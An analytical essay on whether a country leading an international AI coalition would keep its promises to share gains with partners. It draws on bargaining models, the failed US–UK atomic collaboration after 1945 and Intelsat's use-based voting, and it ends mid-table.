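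The model also gives reason to doubt expensive gestures. A country that plans to exploit its lead has even more reason than a peaceful one to avoid being attacked first, so it will make any up-front sacrifice that a peaceful country would make. Several years of generous payments before a coalition member gains the lead may therefore reveal little about what it will do afterwards. Sacrifices that the leader will have to make later, whatever it does, have the same weakness. A data centre in a partner's territory is better protection if the partner could seize or disable it, which is the idea behind putting assets in escrow.

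Patell and Guest's "type shift" problem is that even a sincere promise could fail because the country making it may change. New people come to power, and those already there may want different things once dominance is within reach.

In their model, an adversary refrains from attacking only if the chance of such a change is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss if the United States exploited its lead. A partner can make a similar calculation. Suppose that, compared with a deal the leader honours, the partner would be 20 units worse off if it stayed out and 100 units worse off if it joined and was cheated. It should join only if the chance of being cheated is 20 percent or less. If each American election has a 10 percent chance of producing a government that would break the deal, the risk is 19 percent over two elections and 27 percent over three. The partner could accept an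 agreement that shared the gains within two presidential terms but should refuse one that took three.

This reasoning supports short agreements with early payments, and it weakens the case for any plan in which partners give up their own programmes now in return for a share of the gains in the 2040s.

### Would abundance make sharing painless?

MacAskill and Moorhouse also offer a more hopeful argument. If a well-managed transition to advanced AI would make everyone vastly richer, governments might care more about getting through it safely than about their percentage of the gains, since a smaller share of a much larger total could still be worth more. This is a good reason to cooperate while cooperation helps to produce the wealth, but a leader that already has the wealth can keep it all.

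Diminishing returns give a better reason to expect generosity, but they make a promise easier to keep only if it is for a fixed amount rather than a percentage of the gains. With logarithmic utility, giving away 30 lowers a leader's utility by 0.357 when its gains are 100, but by only 0.030 when they are 1,000. Giving away 30 percent lowers it by 0.357 in both cases, because the amount given away grows in proportion to the gains.

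If its partners' leverage has fallen to 20, the leader still does better by refusing to pay even the fixed sum of 30, because losing 20 out of 1,000 lowers its utility by 0.020. But refusing gains it only 0.010, which a little goodwill or embarrassment could outweigh. Abundance therefore helps most with modest promises, since refusing to pay 30 percent gains the leader 0.336, which would take much stronger motives to overcome.

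That may be enough to make joining worthwhile. In the earlier example, the leader had a one-in-ten chance of gaining a decisive lead, and a partner that put in 10 could expect only 9.9 back if the leader would then break its promise to pay 200. If the leader would instead reliably pay anything over 1, the partner's expected return would rise above 10. It would no longer lose by joining, though it would do far worse than with a 200 it could trust. The partner might reasonably prefer a small, reliable fixed sum to the promise of a large percentage, as long as it had no better use for its 10.

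Some things stay scarce even amid abundance, however. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, list the decline of scarcity among the ways that AI might promote peace, but they also cite an argument that AI cannot end scarcity. Power over other countries is scarce by definition, and a leader could find a partner's veto more of a nuisance as its own options expand. Diminishing returns are therefore a better reason to expect the leader to share money than to expect it to share control over decisions.

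### A lead that might not last

A leader has more reason to keep its word if its partners might one day catch up. Suppose V is 1,000 and the partners' remaining leverage is 20. If there is an even chance that the leader will later lose its advantage and its former partners will then inflict a loss of 600, the expected punishment for breaking the promise rises by 300, to 320. Keeping a promise to share 30 percent means giving up only 300, so the leader should keep it.

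There are good reasons for such doubt. Arbel and Tokson describe leaks of knowledge, and researchers cited by Rendall and colleagues say espionage could also make any lead short-lived. Patell and Guest add that if rivals expected to catch up, assurances would only have to last until the balance changed.

Political parties that alternate in office face a similar problem. *A Theory of Political Compromise*, by Dixit, Grossman and Gul, models two parties that divide a fixed pie in every period. The party in power alone decides the split, but its strength changes over time and it may lose office. It can therefore have reason to share some of the pie without outside enforcement, because it may later need the same treatment from its rival. The published version, *The Dynamics of Political Compromise* (2000), also reports that supermajority rules meant to restrain the party in power can reduce compromise,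 presumably because they make losing office less dangerous. Giving the leading member of an AI coalition a permanent veto might likewise weaken that member's reasons to share.

The leader would only just keep the 30 percent promise, though. If the chance of losing the lead were 45 percent instead of 50, the expected punishment would be 290, and the leader would refuse. It would also refuse if the punishment were expected two years from now, because a discount rate of 5 percent a year would bring the total down to about 292. With a ten-year wait, the total would be about 204.

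The leader can also influence its own chances of staying ahead, whereas the parties in the model of party politics do not control how power shifts. It could spend the 300 it withheld on chips, security and research to keep its partners from catching up. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe an extreme version of this, in which a country turns a temporary technological lead into a lasting material advantage by claiming resources in space, without fighting anyone. Fear of losing a lead could therefore make a leader more generous or more determined to entrench itself, and it is hard to know in advance which effect would be stronger.

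A partner that doubts the leader will ever dominate may be willing to join the coalition. But when the time comes to share the gains, whether the leader honours the deal depends on its own estimate of its position, and by then it may know much more than its partners about what its systems can do.

### Law, voters and reputation after a change of government

Real governments face pressures at home and abroad that the simplest version of C leaves out. An American president who refused to share the gains might face lawsuits, hostile voters and foreign governments unwilling to sign anything else. Each of these discourages breaking a promise, but some survive a change of government better than others.

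Domestic law is, in theory, the most durable commitment. An American statute setting the partners' shares would stay in force after an election, and a new president would need Congress to repeal it. But a new Congress could repeal it, and Powell uses the fact that one Congress cannot bind another as an example of why bargainers cannot commit. If the payments depended on annual budgets, Congress might be able to withhold them without repealing the law. It cut ITER's funding in 2007 without a change of president.

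Presidents have also found ways around legal limits. Patell and Guest recount how government lawyers argued that the 2011 air strikes on Libya were not "hostilities" under the War Powers Resolution, which limits the use of force without congressional approval. Government lawyers also argued that the 2018 strikes on Syria were not war in the constitutional sense. Bills introduced in 2014, 2021 and 2023 to strengthen Congress's role all failed to become law. A president could probably restrict partners' access to an AI model less visibly than ordering air strikes. Still, a statute would at least create delay and give opponents in Congress a chance to object, which a private assurance from the president would not.

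Voters are a less reliable protection. Patell and Guest cite a survey experiment by Takei (2025), which found that the political damage leaders would suffer at home for breaking their word can make assurances credible. But they doubt that Americans would punish their leaders for breaking promises to adversaries, particularly if the United States benefited. Voters might feel more loyalty to Canada or Britain than to China. But they might object to sending 30 percent of an enormous windfall abroad, and a government elected on a promise to stop the payments would lose support by continuing them.

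A deal can fail for domestic reasons even if keeping it would benefit the leading country as a whole. Powell models a state with two factions, in which the faction in power may choose a war that shrinks the country's total wealth because victory improves its chance of staying in office. The temptation is greater when office brings a larger share of the spoils. A government could abandon an AI coalition for the same reason, so partners that consider only how much a breach would harm the United States may overestimate their safety.

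A new government inherits its country's reputation and can still damage it. But reputation constrains a country through its future dealings with others, so Patell and Guest expect foreign disapproval to matter much less to a state that no longer needs other countries. They think it would still matter somewhat. The United States might still prefer being an admired source of prosperity to ruling over resentful subjects, but Patell and Guest conclude that this preference is probably too weak to make a commitment credible by itself.

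*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a commitment device has to be strong enough for the stakes, and doubts that any realistic one could be when states believe their survival is at risk. Partners in a coalition would mostly be bargaining over money and influence, so their position is less hopeless. But when V is 1,000, the leader gains 300 by breaking a 30 percent promise. If the partners' remaining leverage is worth 20, law, voters and reputation together would still have to take another 280 from the leader to protect that promise. They could more plausibly protect a fixed payment of 30, which needs only another 10.

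Britain had to rely on the same protections after 1945, when the United States had a new president and Congress was writing a new law on atomic energy.

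## Did the United States keep its atomic promises to Britain?

The United States did not keep its main atomic promise to Britain. In 1944, President Roosevelt agreed with Winston Churchill that their countries would keep collaborating fully after the war. Less than two years later, President Truman signed a law that ended nearly all of that collaboration, and the two countries did not fully restore it until 1958, after Britain had built its own bombs. The case is closer than CERN or ITER to what partners in an AI coalition fear, because the joint effort produced a weapon that only one country then held.

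### What Britain contributed

In the spring of 1940, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two émigré physicists at Birmingham University, calculated that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make an extremely efficient explosive. By July 1941, a British committee code-named Maud had worked out how to build a bomb. The historian Andrew Brown, in *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, calls Britain the first state to decide to acquire an atomic bomb.

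Roosevelt then proposed a joint project, but the British thought they were ahead and showed little interest. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had warned that the first country to enrich uranium could "dictate terms to the rest of the world", and he did not want Britain to depend on the goodwill of even a trusted ally.

A year later, Britain no longer had a choice. It could not spare the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant, and the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, told Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Michael Perrin, a senior official on the British project, predicted that the Americans would soon be so far ahead that they would "see no reason for our butting in", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *British Nuclear Program* (2017).

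Churchill was therefore in a fairly weak bargaining position when he pressed Roosevelt for access in 1943. *The Bomb and the Special Relationship* (Kimball, 2007) describes how American officials asked for British results while refusing to give their own. That May, Churchill came to Washington with studies of an independent British bomb project, and Roosevelt reluctantly agreed to share. They signed a formal agreement at Quebec in August.

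Britain then gave up its atomic projects at home and sent 19 scientists to the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American bomb programme (the Manhattan Project), kept the British out of the plutonium plants, so none of them went home with a complete picture of the programme. Gordon Arneson, who later handled atomic affairs at the State Department, told Johnson (1989) in *R. Gordon Arneson Oral History Interview* that Groves still thought the British had been very helpful.

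### What the leaders promised

The International Churchill Society's *80th Anniversary of US-UK Agreement about Development of Nuclear Weapons* (2023) reprints the Quebec Agreement, in which Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third party without the other's consent. Scientists working on the same research would exchange information fully, but the two countries would share information about the design and operation of large plants only as far as this helped finish the project quickly.

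Britain got almost no guarantee of a share in post-war profits. Because the United States was paying for most of the production, the president would decide how the two countries divided any industrial or commercial advantages. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the president considered "fair and just and in harmony with the economic welfare of the world". He told Cherwell in May 1944 that he could not have got better terms and had "no fear that they will maltreat us or cheat us".

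Roosevelt and Churchill went further in September 1944 at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York. They initialled a short note under which full collaboration "for military and commercial purposes" would continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it. This was the written promise Britain needed, but Brown writes that Roosevelt never disclosed it to any member of his government, and when he died in April 1945, American officials had no authenticated copy. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, had to ask the British for one. Churchill, in *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, enclosed a photograph of the note that a trusted officer had flown out.

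Arneson told Johnson that a naval officer in charge of White House files had seen the code name "tube alloys", thought it might refer to torpedo tubes, and filed the only American copy with the navy's papers. Arneson remembered the lost document as the Quebec Agreement, but the story fits the Hyde Park note better.

By the autumn of 1945, neither of the signatories, Roosevelt and Churchill, was in office. In Washington that November, Truman, Churchill's successor Clement Attlee and the Canadian prime minister, Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. It left the details to the Combined Policy Committee, which the Quebec Agreement had set up with three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. Robert Patterson, the new secretary of war, told the committee that there had been too little time to draft a formal replacement for the agreement,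 according to State Department minutes. Groves does not seem to have wanted a generous one. Arneson recalled that Groves's instructions for an evening's negotiation at the British embassy were "don't give an inch, but be polite about it."

### How the promise failed

Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations* traces the dispute that followed. Britain announced that it would build large reactors to make plutonium and asked for the engineering knowledge it needed. The Combined Policy Committee, which was responsible for settling disagreements about the Quebec Agreement, deadlocked in April 1946 and sent the matter back to the governments.

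Attlee argued that America had accumulated the engineering knowledge only because the allies had agreed to put the plants there, so "full and effective cooperation" had to mean at least a full exchange of information and a fair division of materials. Truman quotes his reply of 20 April in *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs. He called the phrase "very general" and said that nobody had told him it would oblige the United States to help Britain build a plant. "Had that been done," he wrote, "I would not have signed the memorandum." He took the words to cover only basic science.

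Truman had a good case that withholding plant designs from Britain after the war did not break the Quebec Agreement, which limited the exchange of designs to what the wartime project required. His case was much weaker under the Hyde Park note, which provided for continued military and commercial collaboration after the war. But the note was an initialled record of a conversation, and Roosevelt had died and could not explain what he had meant by it.

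Greed was not the Americans' only reason for ending the exchange of information. The three leaders had just asked the United Nations to set up a commission to control atomic energy, and Truman did not want people to say that they had agreed the very next morning to build another atomic plant. The UN Charter requires members to register their international agreements, so a new agreement could not easily have stayed secret. American officials also worried about putting plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain. Attlee had a good answer to the UN objection, which was to ask why only the exchange of information had to stop when the countries were still cooperating on raw materials, to the substantial benefit of the United States.

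Attlee urged Canada's prime minister, Mackenzie King, to take a strong position on the meaning of the November memorandum, but King declined, according to State Department correspondence from May 1946. Attlee sent Truman a long final appeal on 7 June. Truman did not answer at once because Congress was still working on its atomic energy bill, which he signed on 1 August.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, often called the McMahon Act, moved the American programme from the army to a civilian commission. The first version, introduced by Senator Brien McMahon, held out some prospect of exchanging scientific information with other countries. In February 1946 the public learned that Soviet spies had been operating in Canada, and Congress then tightened the bill. The final act allowed the death penalty for passing on "restricted data", which included civilian as well as military information.

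American officials could also cite the Act in answer to British complaints. In June 1947, Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, said that people in London felt the United States had not observed the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, Douglas (1947) reported replying that his government was bound by its own legislation.

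### What Congress knew when it passed the Act

Congress knew that Britain had taken part in the project but almost certainly did not know what Roosevelt had promised. In 1945 Truman had publicly described the United States, Britain and Canada as equal partners in atomic energy, a statement that a British MP later quoted in Parliament (Hansard, 1951). But Arneson told Johnson that the congressional committee on atomic energy first heard the terms of the Quebec Agreement from Dean Acheson of the State Department on 12 May 1947. Kimball also dates the disclosure to 1947. Truman knew of at least the Quebec Agreement, because he cited it in his telegram to Attlee more than three months before he signed the Act.

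Churchill came to believe that the Act had passed because Washington did not realise how closely the allies had worked together. According to the University of Toronto Libraries' *December 1953-January 1954*, he wanted a history of the cooperation published to persuade Congress to relax the Act. He had already shown McMahon the Quebec Agreement in January 1952, as he told the House of Commons (Hansard, 1954).

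Disclosure might not have saved the promise. When Acheson read out the terms in 1947, the hearing room was in uproar, and several members walked out at the idea of asking anyone's permission to use the bomb. In July 1949, when the committee already knew about the agreement, Senator Bourke Hickenlooper still called any proposal to give away American secrets "offensive", according to the State Department's *Record of the Meeting of the Joint Congressional Committee on Atomic Energy* (1949). Congress might have been more sympathetic in 1946, before it learned of a secret veto over American weapons. But secrecy certainly hurt Britain in one way, because hardly anyone in Congress knew about the promise and could defend it.

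### Uranium brings Washington back to the table

Britain's strongest remaining bargaining advantage was uranium. The wartime allies bought ore together, much of it from the Belgian Congo, and the United States took all of it during the war. In July 1946, they agreed as a temporary measure to split new supplies 50–50. Britain's programme had barely begun, so its stockpile grew to about 3,200 tons by late 1947, while American bomb production was running short of ore.

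Britain seems to have acquired this leverage partly by accident. An equal split gave it far more uranium than it could use, and each month of shortage made the surplus more valuable to the Americans. In November 1947, Washington decided to reopen talks. Its aims, as Arneson lists them, were to dispose of the British stockpile, get a satisfactory share of the Congo's output, limit what Britain could store, win British help in buying South African uranium, and tidy up the wartime agreements.

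But the United States also had leverage, because Britain was nearly bankrupt and needed money from the Marshall Plan, the American program to rebuild Europe. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records that Senator Arthur Vandenberg threatened to propose conditions on aid to Britain if the talks failed. The State Department opposed linking aid to the talks. According to *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947), Robert Lovett, the department's second-in-command, argued that no British government could give up such an important asset for a sum that would barely ease its financial crisis. He wanted a quick agreement, partly to keep uranium out of the congressional debate on the Marshall Plan.

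Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress that the British arrived at the talks apparently under instructions not to ship "a single pound" of their stockpile. Halfway through, they went home to consult and came back willing to make a deal. Lovett attributed this to a frank explanation that nobody in the West could feel secure if American bomb production suffered. Britain's need for aid from Congress presumably helped too. Canada sat on Britain's side of the table, but Lovett knew that the Canadians had "put in some good words" in London for the Americans.

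The result, on 7 January 1948, was a *modus vivendi*, an informal working arrangement that needed no approval from the Senate.

| Subject | What Britain gave up | What Britain got |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | All Congo ore for two years, 250 tons already on its way to Britain, and most of the stockpile | Enough ore for current operations |
| Use of the bomb | Its right to refuse consent to American use | Release from the same duty to the United States, though it had no bomb yet |
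| Commercial atomic energy | Nothing | An end to the president's power to set the terms |
| Information | Any remaining claim under the Quebec Agreement | Exchange in nine agreed areas, as far as American law allowed |

Lovett was pleased with the modus vivendi's terms on information, telling the committee, "We stand to learn more than we give." Arneson remembered a British official describing it as an agreement among people who disagree. The United States did not reliably share information even in the nine areas the agreement covered. One was the metallurgy of plutonium, but senators were furious when they discovered that an American scientist, Cyril Smith, was going to discuss it in Britain, and the Atomic Energy Commission called off his mission.

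The loss of the consent clause soon mattered. Later in 1948, during the Berlin airlift, the United States stationed aircraft in Britain that could potentially carry atomic bombs, with no explicit agreement on their use. Attlee went to Washington during the Korean War to ask for reassurance, but Acheson stopped Truman from pledging to seek British consent, and Attlee went home without a firm written commitment.

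Uranium had brought the Americans back to negotiate, but Britain gave up most of its stockpile in return for cooperation whose terms the Americans could interpret later. By July 1949, Senator Eugene Millikin thought that the United States "held all the aces" and could get whatever it wanted from the British. He was exaggerating, because the administration was considering a closer partnership and still hoped for more Congo uranium through Britain. The Soviet Union's first bomb test in August made the talks more urgent. They collapsed in February 1950, when the British exposed Klaus Fuchs, one of the scientists they had sent to Los Alamos, as a Soviet spy.

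### Britain's own bomb, Sputnik and the 1958 agreement

In January 1947 a small group of British ministers secretly decided to build a bomb without waiting for the Americans. Bevin argued that Britain could not "acquiesce in an American monopoly". William Penney, who had worked at Los Alamos, led the work and began by pooling what the British scientists had learned there. Britain exploded its first bomb off Australia on 3 October 1952, after the United States had declined to let it use a test site in Nevada.

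The British expected their first atomic test, in October 1952, to restore the partnership, but it did not. Less than a month later, the Americans tested a hydrogen bomb and were well ahead again. Churchill, who had returned to office in 1951, had gone to Washington in January 1952 expecting to shame the Truman administration into giving Britain "a reasonable share of what they have made so largely on our initiative", but he came away with nothing tangible.

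Congress relaxed the Act slightly in 1954 so that American officials could discuss the general characteristics of weapons with NATO allies. It made a larger amendment in 1958, and that year the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which allowed them to exchange weapons information, nuclear materials and equipment.

Historians differ over why the United States agreed to share. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History emphasises Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in October 1957, and argues that the United States agreed once it had no clear military advantage. Brown also gives Sputnik a large part, along with Prime Minister Harold Macmillan, who wrote to ask President Eisenhower, "What are we going to do about these Russians?" Kimball puts more weight on British weapons, attributing the renewed American interest in Britain to Cold War pressures and Britain's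 successful bomb programme.

The order of events suggests that Sputnik prompted Eisenhower's promise. He and Macmillan announced their Declaration of Common Purpose on 25 October 1957, three weeks after the launch. Britain had tested its first fission bomb five years earlier, but it did not test a successful hydrogen bomb until 8 November. The hydrogen bomb test therefore cannot explain the promise, though it may have helped to persuade Congress the next year.

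Sputnik probably explains why the agreement came when it did, but it frightened all of NATO, and only Britain got the agreement. Britain got it because of its own weapons. The 1958 amendment reserved the closest cooperation on weapons for allies that had already made substantial progress on their own, and Britain was the only one that had. Even before Sputnik, in the summer of 1956, the US Air Force decided to share some of its targeting plans with the Royal Air Force because British bombers were coming into service with a few atomic bombs.

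This was more a new bargain with an ally that had become useful again than a promise kept late, and Britain's wartime contribution seems to have counted for little. Holmes (2016), in *The collapse and resurrection of the Anglo-American nuclear relationship, 1945-1958*, argues that the bargain left Britain in a lopsided relationship and ended its pursuit of an independent deterrent. Britain went on to base its weapons on American designs and to buy American Polaris missiles.

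### How an AI coalition would differ

Members of an AI coalition could avoid some of Britain's mistakes. Roosevelt made his promises secretly during the war, through executive agreements that Arneson thought bound only the people who signed them. A coalition formed in peacetime could publish its terms and ask the US Congress to approve them, so the next president could not claim ignorance of them. A treaty would also make the "type shift" problem, in which a new government wants different things, less severe than it was in 1945. But publication would not have settled what "full and effective cooperation" meant, and a public agreement could easily be just as vague.

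The American lead was also much smaller than a decisive lead. The monopoly lasted only from July 1945 to August 1949, and even then the United States needed foreign uranium and bases in Britain. This should worry coalition partners, because the promise failed without the extreme "power shift" that a decisive lead would bring. The return to cooperation in 1958 should not reassure them much, because it took a rival that could frighten the United States, and a leader with a decisive lead would have no such rival.

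Britain could also recover on its own because its scientists had brought home much of what they needed, and a bomb like those of 1945 was still a formidable weapon in 1952. A partner that had only used the leader's AI through remote servers would bring home much less, and the technology it was trying to match would be improving faster. Britain faced this problem to a lesser degree when the United States tested a far more powerful hydrogen bomb less than a month after Britain's first atomic test.

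American fears about British security were justified. Fuchs had passed weapons secrets to the Soviet Union, and so had other people with access to the joint work. Donald Maclean, who handled atomic affairs at the British embassy in Washington from 1944 to 1948, defected to Moscow in 1951. The leading member of an AI coalition could have equally good reasons to withhold model weights from its partners, but they would find it hard to tell whether it really feared spies or was using them as an excuse.

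Britain also claimed a right to know how to make a weapon, and such knowledge is harder for a leader to share than money. The Americans were more relaxed about commerce. In the talks that followed the November 1945 memorandum, the two sides were already working on an exchange of letters that would have lifted any restriction on Britain's industrial use of atomic energy. The United States had little to lose from that concession, because atomic energy was not yet producing any profits to divide. Churchill had left Britain's share of any future profits to the president's sense of fairness. An AI coalition could instead write its members' shares and votes into its founding agreement.

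## Do votes and shares based on use protect weaker members?

Intelsat, an international consortium formed in 1964, owned and ran the first global system of communications satellites. Its founding agreement gave each member a share of the ownership and votes based on how much it used the system. The United States began with a majority of the votes and a technical lead that its allies could not match for years, yet in 1973 it gave up that majority under an agreement it could have blocked. This is somewhat reassuring for partners in an AI coalition, but most of the conditions that made the concession easy were specific to satellites.

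### From telephone calls to votes

The founders divided up Intelsat before anyone had used it, so they had to estimate each country's use. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), they based the estimate on international telephone traffic, and the United States was the largest user. They also counted domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres, which raised the American share further because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

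Forethought puts the American share of the votes at 60.1 percent, with a guaranteed minimum of 50.5 percent. The treaty's annex, reprinted in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 61 percent. The annex is probably right, because its shares add up to exactly 100 percent and its American share is consistent with the minimum. Countries that joined later could take no more than 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink in proportion. At most, this would reduce a 61 percent share to 50.6 percent and a 60.1 percent share to 49.9 percent, which is below the guaranteed minimum.

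Each founder paid its share of the building costs, which the treaty estimated at $200 million, and owned the same share of the satellites. Britain had 8.4 percent, and France and West Germany had 6.1 percent each. The shares then stayed fixed unless members joined, left or declined to help pay extra costs, so a country gained no votes if its traffic doubled.

The United States could win any vote on ordinary matters by itself. But 14 kinds of important decision, including those on the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts and launches, needed its votes plus at least 12.5 from other members. Canada, Australia and Japan had 8.5 votes between them, so the United States needed some European support. The European founders had 30.5 votes and could block an important decision if they voted together.

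Their veto on four of these matters had a time limit. If the committee had not agreed after 60 days on a satellite type, budget item, contract or launch needed for the first global system, the United States needed only 8.5 votes beyond its own. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that many, and the United States had insisted on including them in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. As new members joined, the three countries' combined votes could fall to about 7, and the United States would then need another supporter.

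The allies could therefore delay or block some decisions, but they could not pass anything that the United States opposed. Forethought notes that the committee made most decisions unanimously. Members may have rarely disagreed, or they may have settled disagreements knowing how a vote would go.

The United States also had influence through the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), a private company that Congress authorized in 1962 and that managed the system for Intelsat. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of COMSAT's shares and the public owned the other half, while the American president appointed three of its 15 directors. COMSAT ordered Intelsat's first satellite before the partners signed anything.

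### What changed in 1973

The permanent agreement, printed in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), took effect on 12 February 1973 and tied each member's share to its actual use. An accompanying operating agreement, in the Government of Malta's text of the same treaty (1971), measured use by the charges each member owed over the previous six months and reset the shares every March. A member that used nothing still kept a 0.05 percent share.

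No member of the new board could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much its country used the system. The board divided any excess equally among its other members. If use had entitled the United States to 60 percent and there were 20 other board members, each would have gained one percentage point, whether it represented Britain or a group of small countries.

Substantive decisions needed the support of either four board members with two-thirds of the votes or all but three members, however many votes they held. The United States could no longer impose a decision alone. With 40 percent of the votes, it could still block one if at least three other board members sided with it.

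COMSAT lost its position as manager more slowly. Intelsat was to have its own director general by the end of 1976, and COMSAT stayed on as a contractor until 1979. The United States had wanted to concede less. In October 1967 it proposed keeping COMSAT as manager "at least for the present", according to *INTELSAT Conference Issues*, an American briefing paper.

### Why the United States gave up control

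The talks happened because the 1964 treaty required Intelsat's committee to report on permanent arrangements by January 1969 and the United States to call a conference within three months. But the treaty did not require the United States to accept any particular result. The old terms, which favoured the Americans, stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so Washington lost nothing under the treaty by delaying. The new agreement came three years after the target date of January 1970. It also needed approval from countries holding two-thirds of the old shares, and the United States could block it because it held more than half.

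The Americans had accepted this duty because they expected their lead to shrink. The US State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation* (February 1964) predicted that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" in the system's first years, and that the Europeans would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT run the temporary one. According to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*, American officials also told the Soviet Union in 1964 that the country which had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence over the organisation's "early years".

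The trade made sense for a country with a temporary advantage. The United States got quick approval and control over the choice of satellite, which mattered because it wanted a system that could serve poor countries as well as the busy Atlantic routes. It gave up influence later, when it expected to have less anyway. A country that expected its lead in AI to grow would have reason to keep its later influence instead. Forethought accepts that the United States may be less willing to make this trade if its dominance grows over time.

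The United States also needed other countries to use the satellites. An international call by satellite needs a ground station at each end, and foreign governments had to build the stations or let Americans build them. Governments also had to reserve radio frequencies through an international body in which each country had one vote. The partners' leverage probably grew with the system, because every new country that connected made the network more valuable and added to what the United States would lose if its partners left. In the earlier model of a leader's promise, C would have risen along with V.

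This leverage had limits, because a country that closed its ground station would also have lost its own satellite calls. European governments had considered threatening to build a rival system but realised that they lacked the technology. They insisted on bargaining together, although COMSAT wanted to deal with them one by one. *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State (Ball)* records that in 1964 their chairman told the State Department that they were "determined to negotiate in common". Ground stations and joint bargaining explain why the United States had to offer tolerable terms, but not why the cap was 40 percent rather than 50.

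Cold War politics gave the United States another reason to want willing partners. President Kennedy's government had chosen a shared system before its allies seriously pressed it to. It wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in countries that might otherwise turn to the Soviet Union. Forcing a system on those countries would have undermined its effort to win influence there. More than 60 countries had joined the permanent agreement when it took effect, compared with 19 on the original list, so the United States also had many more countries it could offend.

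The most important difference from AI is that losing votes at Intelsat did not threaten American security. In 1964 the Pentagon considered sharing satellites with the commercial system. Chayes reported that the European conference thought the plan a "political non-starter", and that Sweden and Austria would not join a system that set aside half its capacity for the American military. The United States used separate military satellites instead, and the 1971 text exempted systems built solely for national security. The commercial satellites could make an ally dependent on Intelsat for telephone calls, but they gave nobody the means to coerce that ally.

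The United States also had power outside Intelsat's voting system, because Europe had no launcher of its own and wanted American rockets for its regional satellites. Washington would not promise to launch a separate system that it considered harmful unless two-thirds of Intelsat's members approved it. In January 1971 the senior diplomat U. Alexis Johnson, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, told COMSAT's president that he saw "only the remotest possibility" of such approval. The United States later used this leverage over Europe's Symphonie satellite.

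The duty to renegotiate set the timetable, but it probably would not have been enough on its own. If the United States had refused, it would have offended countries it needed as customers and wanted as allies, while agreeing meant giving up some influence over a telephone business. An AI coalition can copy the duty by putting a date for renegotiation in a treaty. It would be much harder to recreate a technology that loses much of its value when partners leave and gives the leader little military advantage over them.

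### How a growing leader dilutes its partners

Suppose a coalition shares a computing system and allots shares and votes in proportion to each member's use of it. At first the leader uses 60 units of computing for its own AI research and the partners use 40 between them, so the partners hold 40 percent of the shares and votes. The leader then expands its research and uses 600 units, while the partners' use stays the same. The partners now account for 40 of the 640 units used, so their holding falls to 6.25 percent.

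The leader has not broken the agreement. To keep their 40 percent, the partners would have had to increase their use to 400 units and pay for it, even if they had nothing useful to do with the extra computing. A leader whose AI systems do much of its research could easily find work for ten times as much computing, but its partners might not, especially if they had closed their own frontier programmes when they joined.

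International telephone traffic is much harder to expand in this way, because each call needs someone in another country to answer it. American use of Intelsat could hardly have grown tenfold while everyone else's stayed the same. The main exceptions were calls between distant parts of the United States, which had already inflated the American share in 1964. Similarly, a leader could expand nearly all of its internal AI research without any increase in other members' use.

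Intelsat compensated members whose shares shrank by making those whose shares grew buy the difference, at a price based on the assets' original cost. Suppose the coalition's system cost 1,000 to build and is now worth 10,000. Partners whose share fell from 40 percent to 6.25 percent would receive 337.5, before any deduction for wear, for a stake now worth 3,375. Original cost was a fairly reasonable basis for Intelsat, whose first treaty set charges to cover expenses and "an adequate compensation for use of capital". If an AI coalition expects very large profits, partners should insist on a price that reflects them.

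### Whose use counts?

The measure of use that a coalition chooses could matter more than its voting rules. Intelsat measured use by what it billed each member, which the member could check against the traffic through its own ground stations. In an AI coalition, the leader would probably run the data centres and keep the records, and its partners would see only their own use.

Billing also discourages members from exaggerating their use, but it works poorly on a member that owns most of the system. A member with 93.75 percent of the shares gets back 93.75 percent of whatever part of its bill goes to the owners as a return on their capital. Unless the leader was short of computing power, running unnecessary research to gain votes would cost it little more than the electricity and wear on the chips.

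Measuring use in chip-hours instead of bills would create another problem. A new chip can do far more work in an hour than an old one, and a more efficient model can do more with either. If the leader kept the best chips and models for itself, its partners could keep 40 percent of recorded use while their share of the useful work fell.

The permanent Intelsat agreement offers a partial answer to the question of internal research, because only some kinds of use carried votes under it. International public services did, as did domestic services across seas, foreign territory or certain natural barriers. Other domestic services increased a member's ownership and its share of the costs but gave it no extra votes. An AI coalition could treat a leader's internal research the same way, so the leader would pay for its 600 units but gain no votes from them.

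The leader could reasonably object that it would be paying for most of the system while its partners decided how to run it. In the example, where all its use is research, the leader would have no votes at all, so a workable rule would have to give it some other claim. Members would also argue about what counts as internal use. A research project might improve the shared model as well as the leader's private one, and the leader would usually be the first to know which models had improved.

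### What a cap can achieve

The table applies a cap like Intelsat's to the same example. In the last row, the leader runs 540 of its 600 units in data centres outside the coalition.

| Case | Recorded use, leader and partners | Partners' ownership | Partners' votes | Computing under coalition rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, no cap | 60 and 40 | 40 percent | 40 percent | All 100 units |
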